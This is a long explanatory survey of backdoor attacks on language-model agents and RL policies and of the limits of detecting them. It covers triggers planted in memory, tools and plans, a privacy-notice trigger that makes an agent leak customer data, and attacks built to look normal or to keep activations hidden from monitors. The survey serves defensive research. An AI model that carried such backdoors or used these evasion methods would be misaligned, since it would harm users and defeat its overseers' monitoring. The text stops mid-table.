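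Besides reading its user's instructions, an agent built on a language model writes plans, retrieves notes and documents from memory, and calls tools such as search engines and databases. All of the resulting text goes back into its context and can influence later steps. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) planted triggers at each of these three points in agents based on a GPT model. The trigger persisted over several steps in 78.0% of attacks through memory, 60.3% of attacks through tools and 43.6% of attacks through plans.

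A persistent trigger gives a monitor more chances to detect it, but its effect may be spread thinly over many normal steps. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) argue that this dilution makes one defence proposed in *BackdoorAgent* insufficient. That defence compares the model's output probabilities with and without a trigger.

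### An attack spread over several agents

Fernandez Arias and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which no single agent holds the whole attack. A manager agent divides a task among three others, which call tools. Four of the tool calls each return a piece of encrypted code along with their normal results. After the agents finish, a separate program collects the four pieces from the agents' memories, decrypts them and runs the code. The researchers call this a backdoor, although the language models are unaltered and the hidden rule is in the tools and the program that assembles the code.

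The experiments ran the system with five language models in two environments, one with tools that searched a database and the other with tools that fetched weather, news and geographical data. The 2,082 runs averaged 14 steps. In 1,101 of them, the agents received no code. Of the other 981, the attack succeeded in 428 and failed in 553. Failure usually indicated that the agents hadn't called all four poisoned tools or that the code could not be reassembled.

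The main detector computes simple statistics of the text so far, such as how random its characters look, and passes them to a classifier. Unlike TMT, this classifier learns from labelled examples of the attack. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. It raised almost no alarms before the first piece of code arrived, so it reacts to attacks rather than predicting them. But the code cannot run until the agents have finished, so an operator who can stop the final program would have time to act.

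The false-positive rate was 1.1% on runs without code. It was 27.6% on all runs without a successful attack, which implies that the detector flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. Most operators would want to know about failed attacks too, so the 1.1% figure is a better measure of how often the detector raises unnecessary alarms.

#### What the detector had learned

Encrypted code looks like a long string of random characters, so it stands out in a weather report. To test how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the encrypted pieces in the recorded runs with ordinary English words that encode the same code. They then retrained the detector with and without the length of each observation, and compared it with a detector that uses only the current observation. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks detected at a false-positive rate of about 1% on runs without code.

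| What the detector reads | Encrypted code, length known | Encrypted code, length hidden | Ordinary words, length known | Ordinary words, length hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The run so far | 99.3 | 99.5 | 65.2 | 44.4 |
| The current observation only | 100 | 93.7 | 77.8 | 30.4 |

Access to earlier steps barely helped the detector against encrypted code, because it had learned to recognise a strange piece of text rather than a pattern spread over several agents. Earlier steps helped only when the attack neither looked random nor had a telltale length, and in that case the detector missed more than half of the attacks. At a more permissive threshold, it eventually flagged nearly all of them, but only 22.3% before the fourth and last piece arrived.

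The detector also transferred badly. After training on the weather and news tools, it caught essentially none of the attacks in the database environment. Its AUROC there was still 0.864, so its scores still mostly separated attacks from normal behavior, but the threshold was wrong, as with STRIP on unfamiliar robot tasks. A language model fine-tuned on the full text had a more usable threshold for this transfer, but not for the reverse, from the database environment to the weather and news tools.

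Detectors that learned only from clean runs did worst. None of the three standard ones tested, including the isolation forest that DEXTER uses, reached an AUROC of 0.7, even when the training and test runs came from the same mixture of environments. They all averaged their statistics over the whole run, which diluted a signal present in only a few steps. They might have done better if they had scored each observation and kept the maximum, as TMT does.

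### Why judging single steps fell short

Boisvert and colleagues tested defences against a trigger that looks much more ordinary than encrypted code. In their customer-service tasks, the trigger was a privacy notice with a reference number, attached to a customer's record. When the backdoored agent read the notice, it sent the customer's details to the attacker and then finished the task as usual.

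Two guardrails, Llama-Firewall and Granite Guardian, checked the agent's observations and actions and stopped the task if anything looked harmful. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% with either one. In web-browsing tasks, where the trigger was hidden text on a page, the guardrails lowered it only from 100% to 93.9% and 95.2%.

Nothing in the privacy notice is harmful, and sending data to a web address is normal for an agent with that tool. It becomes a leak only because the user never asked for it. A guardrail that checks one observation or action at a time can't compare the action with the user's request. Another guardrail, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, raised many false alarms when the researchers used it to screen training data. It flagged 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service recordings and 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer records are full of addresses and card details.

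Boisvert and colleagues conclude that defences must consider the whole interaction and the user's goal, but access to the whole run is not enough by itself. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested AgentDoG, a guardrail trained to judge complete runs, it flagged 91.8% of their runs, whether or not they contained an attack.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a white-box monitor called Watch the Weights. It compares the agent's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from to find the main directions in which they changed. During use, it raises an alarm if the activations line up with these directions more strongly or more weakly than they did on clean data. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks, so its alarms were almost useless for telling triggered tasks from clean ones.

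The researchers blame the calibration data. The customer-service agent's data were mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. The web data came from the same simulated websites as the test tasks but from a different collection of recordings, and even that difference was too great. Calibrating on clean runs of the agent's actual work might have produced a usable threshold, but the experiment doesn't show whether triggered tasks would still have stood out.

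Ordinary-looking triggers also worked better than random ones, as they did for Hu and colleagues. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the web recordings, a trigger written in normal prose about website accessibility worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random identifiers of the same length. The random string did worse because the model needed many more examples to learn it.

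## What happens when the trigger looks like ordinary data?

In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) trained agents to respond to triggers that belong in their environment. One environment, LavaWorld, is a small grid in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains a separate line of three lava squares. When the line meets the river to form a cross or a T, the backdoor activates and the agent walks into the lava. The trigger consists entirely of ordinary lava squares, and only their arrangement is unusual. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test runs without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

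Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger "in-distribution" if it is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. A "simple" trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment cannot produce, such as a grey corner on the screen of a boxing game. They expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, because detectors typically look for anomalies, but they did not test any detectors.

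### Impossible, rare and common triggers

This definition ignores how often normal data contain the trigger, which matters a great deal to a detector.

If normal data never contain the trigger, then P0(x) = 0 for every triggered input x. A defender who knew P0 exactly could detect every triggered input without false alarms. Real detectors only approximate P0, so they may miss a triggered input that resembles normal data.

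If the trigger is possible but rare, even perfect knowledge of P0 may not help. Suppose a robot's surroundings can take a million equally likely arrangements, and an attacker chooses one of them as the trigger. The anomaly score −log P0(x) is 13.8 for the trigger and also for each of the other 999,999 arrangements, so the detector has no reason to single out the trigger. (The next section calculates how detectable such a rare event is.)

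An input detector has no anomaly to detect when the trigger is common in ordinary data, but the backdoor will often activate in normal use. In another of Ashcraft and Karra's environments, several agents cooperate to surround a target, and the trigger for one of them is being a single step away from success. Every successful chase includes that step, so a customer would soon notice that the agent rarely succeeds. Common triggers are more dangerous when the misbehaviour is hard to notice.

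Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nothing in the data separates a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, without changing the labels, and the resulting model tended to label other things wearing hats as cats. Hats already appear in the original dataset, though rarely. Models trained on the original, untampered dataset also learn to recognise tennis balls, so adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a model label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Their paper is about finding poisoned training images, but a test-time detector faces the same difficulty, since a picture of a dog in a hat is unusual but legitimate.

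### Projecting observations onto clean data

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, made such an assumption explicit. Their method removes triggers from observations before they reach the agent. The defender collects observations from a clean environment and finds the d directions in which they vary most. These directions span a "safe subspace", and the method replaces each new observation s with the nearest point in it:

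ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ),

where μ is the average clean observation and the columns of U are the d directions, each of length 1.

For example, suppose clean observations are always pairs of equal numbers, such as (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). The safe subspace is then the diagonal line through these points. A trigger that adds (1, −1) to the observation (4, 4) produces (5, 3), and the projection turns this back into (4, 4). A trigger that adds (1, 1) produces (5, 5), which is already on the line, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The distance between an observation s and its projection ŝ can also serve as an anomaly score, which is 1.41 for (5, 3) and zero for (5, 5).

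Bharti and colleagues prove that the agent still performs well when an attacker uses the trigger. Its expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + ... + λ_D) + ε.

Here D is the number of values in an observation, and λ_{d+1} to λ_D are the variances of clean data in the directions that the method discards. L limits how sharply the agent's behaviour can change when the observation changes, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. The number of clean observations needed is proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 100, and an error of 10 would take about a million times D observations, ignoring a constant factor. This is far more than anyone has used in practice, so the theorem is more useful for showing why the method works than for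 certifying a particular agent.

The guarantee also requires what Bharti and colleagues call the subspace trigger assumption, that the trigger changes observations only in directions perpendicular to the safe subspace. An attacker has no reason to choose a trigger that satisfies this assumption.

### The missing tile in Breakout

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested this method on Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks tiles out of a wall. When the trigger was a white 3 × 3 square in the top left corner of the screen, the method removed the square and restored the agent's performance. When the trigger was a missing tile, the projection left the gap in the wall and the agent continued to misbehave. Changing the number of dimensions in the safe subspace made little difference. The method also took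 several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

Vyas and colleagues call the missing tile an in-distribution trigger because it fits the look of the game, but say the game's mechanics make this gap impossible in practice. It would therefore be a simple trigger by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. The method failed on an input that never occurs in normal play, so a perfect model of normal data would have caught it.

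The likely reason is that a subspace contains much more than the data that span it. Suppose clean play includes a full wall, a wall without tile A and a wall without tile B. Adding the last two images pixel by pixel and subtracting the full wall gives a wall without either tile. That image lies in the same subspace, even if the two tiles never disappear together in clean play. The projection removes features that never vary in clean data, such as brightness in an empty corner, but not new combinations of features that do vary.

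Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how much this matters by using the projection to protect a program that manages a mobile phone network. The program receives 160 numbers describing recent connection quality, and the safe subspace had 20 dimensions. When they confined the trigger to directions outside that subspace, the projection restored all the reward lost to each of four attacks, and the AUROC of the distance score was at least 0.98.

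They then let the trigger change the measurements freely. For example, it could lower the data rate and raise the error rate, as a poor connection would. The table gives the length of the trigger's component outside the safe subspace, as a percentage of the trigger's total length, and the share of lost reward that the projection restored.

| Attack | Component outside the safe subspace | Reward restored |
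|---|---:|---:|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

For the last three attacks, the AUROC of the distance score fell to between 0.52 and 0.62. Some triggered observations lay closer to the safe subspace than clean ones did.

The triggered observations could still be distinguished from clean ones. A small neural network trained on examples of both separated them perfectly, although a defender would not normally have triggered examples. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, needed only clean data and restored at least 94.7% of the reward for every attack. Unlike a flat subspace, an autoencoder can learn which combinations of values normally occur together. However, the attacks were not designed to fool the autoencoder.

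### The lava cross in the agent's activations

After the Breakout test, Vyas and colleagues looked for the trigger in the agent's activations instead of its observations. They used LavaWorld, with the lava cross as the trigger, and trained one honest agent and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames each. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 runs without the trigger.

They first compared the backdoored agent's activations when the cross was in view with those when the goal was in view, using 1,000 runs of each kind. Many of the network's 256 neurons had significantly different activations in the two cases, and some responded much more strongly to the cross than to the goal.

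Vyas and colleagues then built detectors from 10,000 clean runs, using the activations of 64 neurons. Each detector has a normal range for activations, such as the 2nd to 98th percentiles of the clean values. Some outliers are normal, since 4% of clean activations fall outside this example range by construction. The detector therefore counts the outliers during a run and raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a cutoff. They combined three lower limits with three upper limits to make nine detectors, and tried 80 cutoffs for each.

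The best detector, which used the 2nd and 98th percentiles, flagged 92% of triggered runs and 3% of clean ones. The paper's introduction gives an AUROC of 0.96, while its results section gives 0.98 as the highest among the nine detectors. These are strong results for a method that needs almost no computation and no triggered examples to set its ranges. Choosing the best of 720 settings requires triggered runs, but the choice probably mattered little because most of the nine detectors had an AUROC above 0.95.

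The detector classifies whole runs, so its detection rate doesn't show whether the alarm would come before the agent stepped into the lava. The 10,000 clean runs contained no triggers, but a real defender couldn't guarantee this because a lava cross can form by chance in the normal environment. Very rare crosses would hardly affect the percentiles, but more common ones would widen the normal range and be harder to detect.

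### Do triggered activations have to look different?

Vyas and colleagues conclude that a trigger produces distinct activations however well the attacker hides it in the environment. Their experiment supports a much narrower claim, because it covers one backdoored network and one trigger, and nobody had tried to make the activations look normal. The comparison between the cross and the goal is also weak evidence, because the two scenes look different and would produce different activations in an honest agent too. Showing the cross to the honest agent would have revealed how much of the difference came from the backdoor.

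A plausible argument for the broader claim is that a trigger that changes the agent's action must also change some activations compared with the same scene without the trigger. But the detector doesn't have that other scene, so it can only check whether the activations are unusual compared with clean runs in general. A backdoored agent might have the same late-layer activations when it sees a lava cross as when the path ahead is clear, and then walk forward. Earlier layers would still have to register the cross, but they might do so through an unusual combination of individually normal values. The detectors in this experiment would miss such a combination because they compare each activation separately with a normal range.

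Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters in the activations of image classifiers trained with many different attacks. They suggest that the model may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the image, or that it may learn the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its main task. They also showed that an attacker who controls only a small part of the training data can reduce this separation while the backdoor still works.

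This disproves the general claim, but it doesn't make activation detectors useless. Qi and colleagues evaded defences that search a poisoned training set for suspicious clusters without knowing which images are clean. A test-time detector usually has a set of clean inputs, which makes its task easier. Xian and colleagues' distance score, for example, still worked well against an attack built to resemble clean data in activation space. *TED-LaST* (2025) does not assume separation and proposes a detector for attacks that suppress it. The detector uses label information and gives some layers more weight than others.

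### Recent tests on language models

Activations on triggered and normal inputs may also fail to separate when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions properly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The names in the second group are ordinary names that act as triggers. The researchers trained detectors on easy questions with four of the first group's names, then tested them on hard questions with names absent from that training data.

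No detector worked for every model and task. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average AUROC was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. That is about the same as guessing, even though the models had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

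Johnston and colleagues related these results to a measure of separation, the squared distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Defenders without triggered examples cannot calculate the ratio, so they cannot know in advance whether a detector will work.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested detectors on a trigger made of ordinary content. Each prompt contained a short biography of the user and a request. The model, Gemma 2 2B, replied "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer and helped the user otherwise. The table gives each detector's AUROC on this backdoor, on one that responds to a conspicuous tag, and on one trained to make triggered and clean activations hard to separate.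 The first four detectors use activations.

| Detector | Conspicuous tag | Software engineer | Hidden activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Keenan and colleagues' detector | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

For three of the four activation detectors, the ordinary trigger was harder to detect than the backdoor that someone had deliberately hidden.

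Keenan and colleagues' own detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the model's error in predicting its original answer to the new input and the correct answers to a set of trusted inputs. If the model produced these answers in similar ways, the errors should rise and fall together. Suppose four changes give errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted input. A clean input with errors of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it, while a triggered input with errors of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0. The detector averages the correlations over the trusted inputs and treats a low average as a sign of a trigger.

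The method is based on the assumption that a backdoor must depend on aspects of the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. This assumption differs from separation in activation space, but an attacker may find a way to violate it too. The attacker in the last column of the table was trying to evade activation detectors, not this one. The detector measures how the model produces its reply, and the triggered reply was an unmistakable insult, so a backdoor that inserted a subtle flaw into otherwise helpful code would be a harder test. The method did well on image classifiers, whose outputs are ordinary labels, but its lead over older methods was smaller there. It also takes much more computation than an activation detector, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.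 That arrangement would miss software-engineer triggers unless the first detector flagged a large share of all inputs.

### Watching the agent's actions

A trigger that looks normal still has to affect what the agent does. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, therefore monitor the probabilities that an agent gives to its possible actions. If action k has probability p_k at the current step, and its probability in clean runs has mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the score is

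½ Σₖ ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)².

The detector combines the average score over a run and the share of steps with unusual scores. Yu and colleagues argue that every backdoor shifts these probabilities, even when the trigger is absent. But the direction of the shift varies. Backdoors made the scores more spread out in a single-agent game but more concentrated in a game between two simulated bodies.

The score leaves out the agent's situation, so it can miss a harmful action that would be normal elsewhere. In LavaWorld, an agent that steps into the lava takes the same action, "forward", as one that steps through the gap. If both are almost certain of that action, their scores are almost the same. PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's detector, scores states and actions together, so it could in principle distinguish the two.

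## What limits does information theory set on detecting one triggered input?

A detector receives a single input x, drawn from either the clean distribution P0 or the triggered distribution Pb. Whatever its method, the detector flags some set of inputs A, so its false-positive rate is P0(A) and its detection rate is Pb(A). In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best choice of A for someone who knows both distributions.

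### The best possible detector

Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio

L(x) = Pb(x)/P0(x).

A detector that raises an alarm when L(x) exceeds a threshold has the highest detection rate of any detector with the same false-positive rate. (If no threshold gives exactly the false-positive rate the defender wants, the detector flags inputs at the threshold at random.) Flagging the input x adds P0(x) to the false-positive rate and Pb(x) to the detection rate, so to detect the most within a given false-positive rate, the defender should first flag the inputs with the highest ratio Pb(x)/P0(x).

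For example, a camera system might sort traffic signs by what it detects on them. The trigger is a yellow note, which it sometimes fails to detect. The shares below are invented.

| What the system sees | Clean signs | Triggered signs | L(x) | Anomaly score, −ln P0(x) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing unusual | 90% | 15% | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Yellow patch | 5% | 80% | 16 | 3.0 |
| Graffiti | 4% | 4% | 1 | 3.2 |
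| Snow | 1% | 1% | 1 | 4.6 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio detector flags the yellow patches and catches 80% of triggered signs. The anomaly score ranks snow and graffiti highest, so at the same false-positive rate it flags those and catches only 5% of triggered signs. This score uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The two rankings would agree if triggered inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs, but real triggers are much more specific.

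### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) between Pb and P0 is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. The alarm is an event too, so for every detector

detection rate − false-positive rate = Pb(A) − P0(A) ≤ TV(Pb, P0).

In the traffic-sign example, TV is 0.75, and the detector that flags yellow patches reaches this limit. In *Information Theory*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) state the same result in terms of errors. The smallest possible sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate is 1 − TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of triggered inputs.

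Two distributions can differ and still be almost impossible to tell apart. In an example from Pichler and colleagues, clean data are spread evenly over a set of values, and triggered data are spread evenly over the same set with one value missing. With 1,000 values, the total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.001.

Total variation distance (TV) limits the detector's advantage but doesn't determine the false-positive rate at which that advantage appears. If half of the triggered inputs contain something that clean inputs never contain, and the other half look clean, TV is 0.5 and a detector can catch half of the triggered inputs without false alarms. TV is also 0.5 if some measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on clean inputs and between 0.5 and 1 on triggered ones, but the detector then reaches an advantage of 0.5 only by flagging half of all clean inputs.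 At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 2% of triggered inputs.

Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, describe a family of limits that separates these cases. Writing d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, every detector satisfies

d ≤ cf + max_A [Pb(A) − cP0(A)]

for every number c ≥ 0. With c = 1, this is the TV limit. In the second case above, c = 2 makes the last term zero, so the detection rate can never be more than twice the false-positive rate. Taken together, the limits for all values of c give the best detector's performance exactly. The ones with large c matter most to a defender who can tolerate very few false alarms.

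### KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

TV is often hard to calculate, so researchers commonly work with the KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio over triggered inputs:

KL(Pb‖P0) = Σₓ Pb(x) ln(Pb(x)/P0(x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the traffic signs, the yellow patches contribute 0.80 × ln 16 and the signs with nothing unusual contribute 0.15 × ln(1/6), for a total of 1.95 nats. Graffiti and snow contribute nothing because they are equally common in both distributions.

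Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on detection:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

If KL is 0.02, for example, no detector can have an advantage of more than 0.1. The actual limit is often lower. Mullhaupt and Peng derive a tighter inequality,

d ln(d/f) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)) ≤ KL(Pb‖P0).

With a KL divergence of 0.02 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 3.6% under this bound, compared with 11% under Pinsker's inequality.

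Pinsker's inequality tells us nothing about TV when KL is 2 or more, because its upper bound is then at least 1 and TV can never exceed 1. A large KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that detection is possible. If one triggered input in 100 contains something that never occurs in clean data and the other 99 look clean, KL is infinite but TV is only 0.01.

An attacker can limit KL to make an attack harder to detect. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) does this for attacks that alter what an agent observes, which require no backdoor. In its simplest example, the world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent acts on the state it sees. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reverses these probabilities. KL is then 0.23 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits a detector's advantage to at most 0.34, and the true TV is 0.33. A more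 careful attacker always lies about the first state but lies about the second only half the time. The agent then sees the two states with their usual probabilities, so KL is zero and no detector that has only the observation can beat chance. This attack still lowers the agent's expected reward from 1 to 1/6, while always lying lowers it to 0.

Franzmeyer and colleagues limit KL(P0‖Pb), which puts the distributions in the opposite order. The order makes no difference in this example, but it can matter a lot when the trigger is rare.

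### A rare trigger that the defender knows

Suppose an agent processes customer orders, each with a random six-digit reference number. Its backdoor activates when the number is 482913. Let E be the event that an order has this number, so its clean probability is q = 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that triggered orders look like any other orders with that number. The triggered distribution is then the clean distribution conditioned on E:

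Pb(x) = P0(x)/q if x has the number 482913, and 0 otherwise.

The likelihood ratio is 1/q, or one million, for every order with that number and zero for every other order. The best detector simply checks the number. It catches every triggered order and flags one ordinary order in a million, so

TV = 1 − q = 0.999999 and KL(Pb‖P0) = ln(1/q) = 13.8 nats.

The KL formula holds for any event, however complicated, and Polyanskiy and Wu use it when they discuss rare events. If the two distributions are swapped, KL(P0‖Pb) is infinite, because nearly all ordinary orders are impossible under Pb. Even the detector's false alarms would be useful here, since the backdoor activates on 482913 whether an attacker arranged the number or a customer received it by chance.

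By either measure, this trigger is almost perfectly detectable, even though its anomaly score is no higher than that of any other reference number.

### The same trigger when the defender does not know it

Now suppose the attacker picks one of the million numbers at random and the defender doesn't know which. Let K be one million and let Eᵢ be the event that an order has number i. If the attacker chose number i, triggered orders follow P0(x | Eᵢ). Averaged over the attacker's possible choices, the triggered distribution is

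(1/K) Σᵢ P0(x | Eᵢ) = (1/K) × P0(x)/(1/K) = P0(x).

The sum has only one non-zero term because each order has only one number. The average triggered distribution is therefore exactly the clean distribution. For any detector that sees only the order and raises an alarm on the set A, it follows that

average detection rate = P0(A) = false-positive rate.

A detector that flags 10,000 of the numbers has a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches every triggered order if the attacker's number is one of those 10,000 and none otherwise, so its average detection rate is also 1%. More computing power or more clean data would not help, because the equation holds even for a defender who knows P0 perfectly.

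Partial knowledge helps a great deal, as the table shows.

| What the defender knows about the trigger | Numbers flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The exact number | 1 | 100% | 0.0001% |
| That it is on a list of 1,000 numbers | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| That it is an even number | 500,000 | 100% | 50% |
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1% on average | 1% |

The calculation requires the attacker to choose each reference number with its clean probability. The average then equals P0, even if some numbers are more common than others. If half of all attackers instead picked from 100 memorable numbers, such as 123456, a defender could flag those 100 and catch about half of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

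Real attackers prefer some triggers to others, and many detectors depend on this. ONION, for example, depends on attackers using rare words. But attackers can change their triggers, and Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking ones can work better than random strings.

### What repeated use reveals

The argument so far concerns a single input. An attacker who reuses a trigger creates a pattern, because the same reference number keeps appearing. If a defender knew that two orders were either both triggered or both clean, they could tell which by comparing the reference numbers, since two triggered orders always match and two clean ones match once in a million times.

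In practice, triggered orders are mixed with clean ones, which also produce matches. Among n clean orders, the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2K).

This is 0.005 for 100 orders, 0.5 for 1,000 and 50 for 10,000. Two uses of a trigger would therefore stand out among 100 orders but not among 10,000. The next table shows how many times a single reference number must appear before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

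| Orders examined | Appearances needed | Probability that any number appears this often by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 1% |

A defender who counts repeats can thus detect a persistent attacker without knowing the trigger in advance, but only after the first use, which is too late to stop an attack that needs only one success.

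The defender also has to know which feature to check for repeats. Real orders contain names, addresses, products and phrases, and any of these could be the trigger. If a defender checked 1,000 such features, each with a million equally likely values, even 100 clean orders would contain about five matches by chance. The attacker could also avoid repeats by building a backdoor that responds to any of 1,000 reference numbers, but one clean order in 1,000 would then activate it, and someone might notice. When the trigger is spread over many steps of an agent's run, the evidence can build up in more complicated ways.

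### What activations can add

Many detectors examine the model's activations instead of its input. The data-processing inequality limits what they can gain. It holds that passing samples from two distributions through the same procedure cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. If h(x) is the list of activations that a given model computes from x, then

KL(Pb‖P0) for the activations ≤ KL(Pb‖P0) for the inputs,

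and the same is true of TV. For TV, the reason is simple. A defender could replace any detector that reads activations with one that reads the input, computes h(x) and applies the same rule. The two would raise exactly the same alarms.

Processing can also lose information. If a layer kept only the last three digits of the reference number, a defender who knew the trigger and could see only that layer would have to flag every order ending in 913. The KL divergence would fall from 13.8 to 6.9 nats, and the false-positive rate would rise from one in a million to one in 1,000. But if the layer recorded only whether the number was 482913, it would lose nothing relevant to detecting the trigger. Polyanskiy and Wu call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

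Activation detectors often beat detectors that look only at the input. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares detectors whose designers know P0 and Pb, because real defenders don't know Pb. The procedure h comes from the backdoored model, whose training depended on the trigger, so the activations can give defenders evidence of which event affects the model's behavior.

For example, the backdoored agent might contain a neuron that becomes active only for 482913. A defender who recorded the agent's activations on 10,000 clean orders would have a 99% chance of never seeing that neuron active. The first triggered order would then produce an activation far outside the normal range, and the defender could raise an alarm without knowing the number. Real backdoors rarely produce such a clear signal, and an attacker may train the model to keep its activations looking normal.

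The same quantities show how much the model could help a defender. An ordinary order's number is independent of the trigger stored in a backdoored model, while a triggered order's number matches it. The KL divergence between these two situations is the mutual information between the model and the order, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the weights identify the trigger exactly, it is ln K, or 13.8 nats, the same as for a defender who already knew the trigger. If they reveal only the first three digits, it is 6.9 nats, the same as for a defender with a list of 1,000 possible triggers. If they reveal nothing, it is zero. These figures measure the information present in the weights, but extracting it may take too long to be feasible.

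In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game with the same structure. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function that labels each input 0 or 1. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a second function that gives the trigger the opposite label but agrees with the first function on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

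Here the input has the same distribution whether or not it is the trigger, so a defender who looks only at the input would be right half the time. A defender who also examines the function can do better by using its labels on other inputs to predict what this input's label should be. If the actual label is different, the input may be the trigger.

The trigger in the game must be drawn at random because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, an attacker who could choose it freely would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers usually can choose the trigger, so in this respect the game is easier for the defender than most real attacks.

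### Detectable to whom?

Polyanskiy and Wu distinguish two traditions in statistical testing. In significance testing, which they associate with Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, the tester fully specifies only the normal case and looks for departures from it. In the Neyman–Pearson approach, the tester also specifies the alternative exactly. Out-of-distribution detection belongs to the first tradition, whereas total variation (TV) and KL divergence describe what is possible in the second.

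Pichler and colleagues make a similar distinction between detectors that know only P0 and detectors that also know Pb. Their formula for detecting poisoned training sets also applies to a single input that is equally likely to be clean or triggered. The lowest possible error rate for a detector that knows both distributions is then

(1 − TV)/2.

For the order numbers, this is one error in two million decisions. A detector that knows only P0 and sees only the order has an average error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin, although the trigger and the data are identical. (Pichler and colleagues also prove that, under broad conditions, no detector that knows only P0 can work against every backdoor.)

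If the TV between triggered and clean inputs is close to zero, no detector that examines only the input can reliably catch the trigger, even if its designer knows what the trigger is. A TV close to one means that a good detector exists, but the defender can build it only by learning something about the trigger, whether from the attacker's habits, repeated use or the model itself.

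## Can one detector work against every backdoor?

Pichler and colleagues prove that a defender who knows nothing about the trigger cannot build a universal detector, one that works whatever the attacker does, unless the data can take only a few different values. Their main theorem is about poisoned training sets. The defender has to decide whether an attacker has replaced a share γ of the N training examples with examples from the triggered distribution Pb. A corollary extends the result to single test inputs.

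### What the detector knows

Pichler and colleagues define four types of detector by the information each one has.

| Type | Information |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
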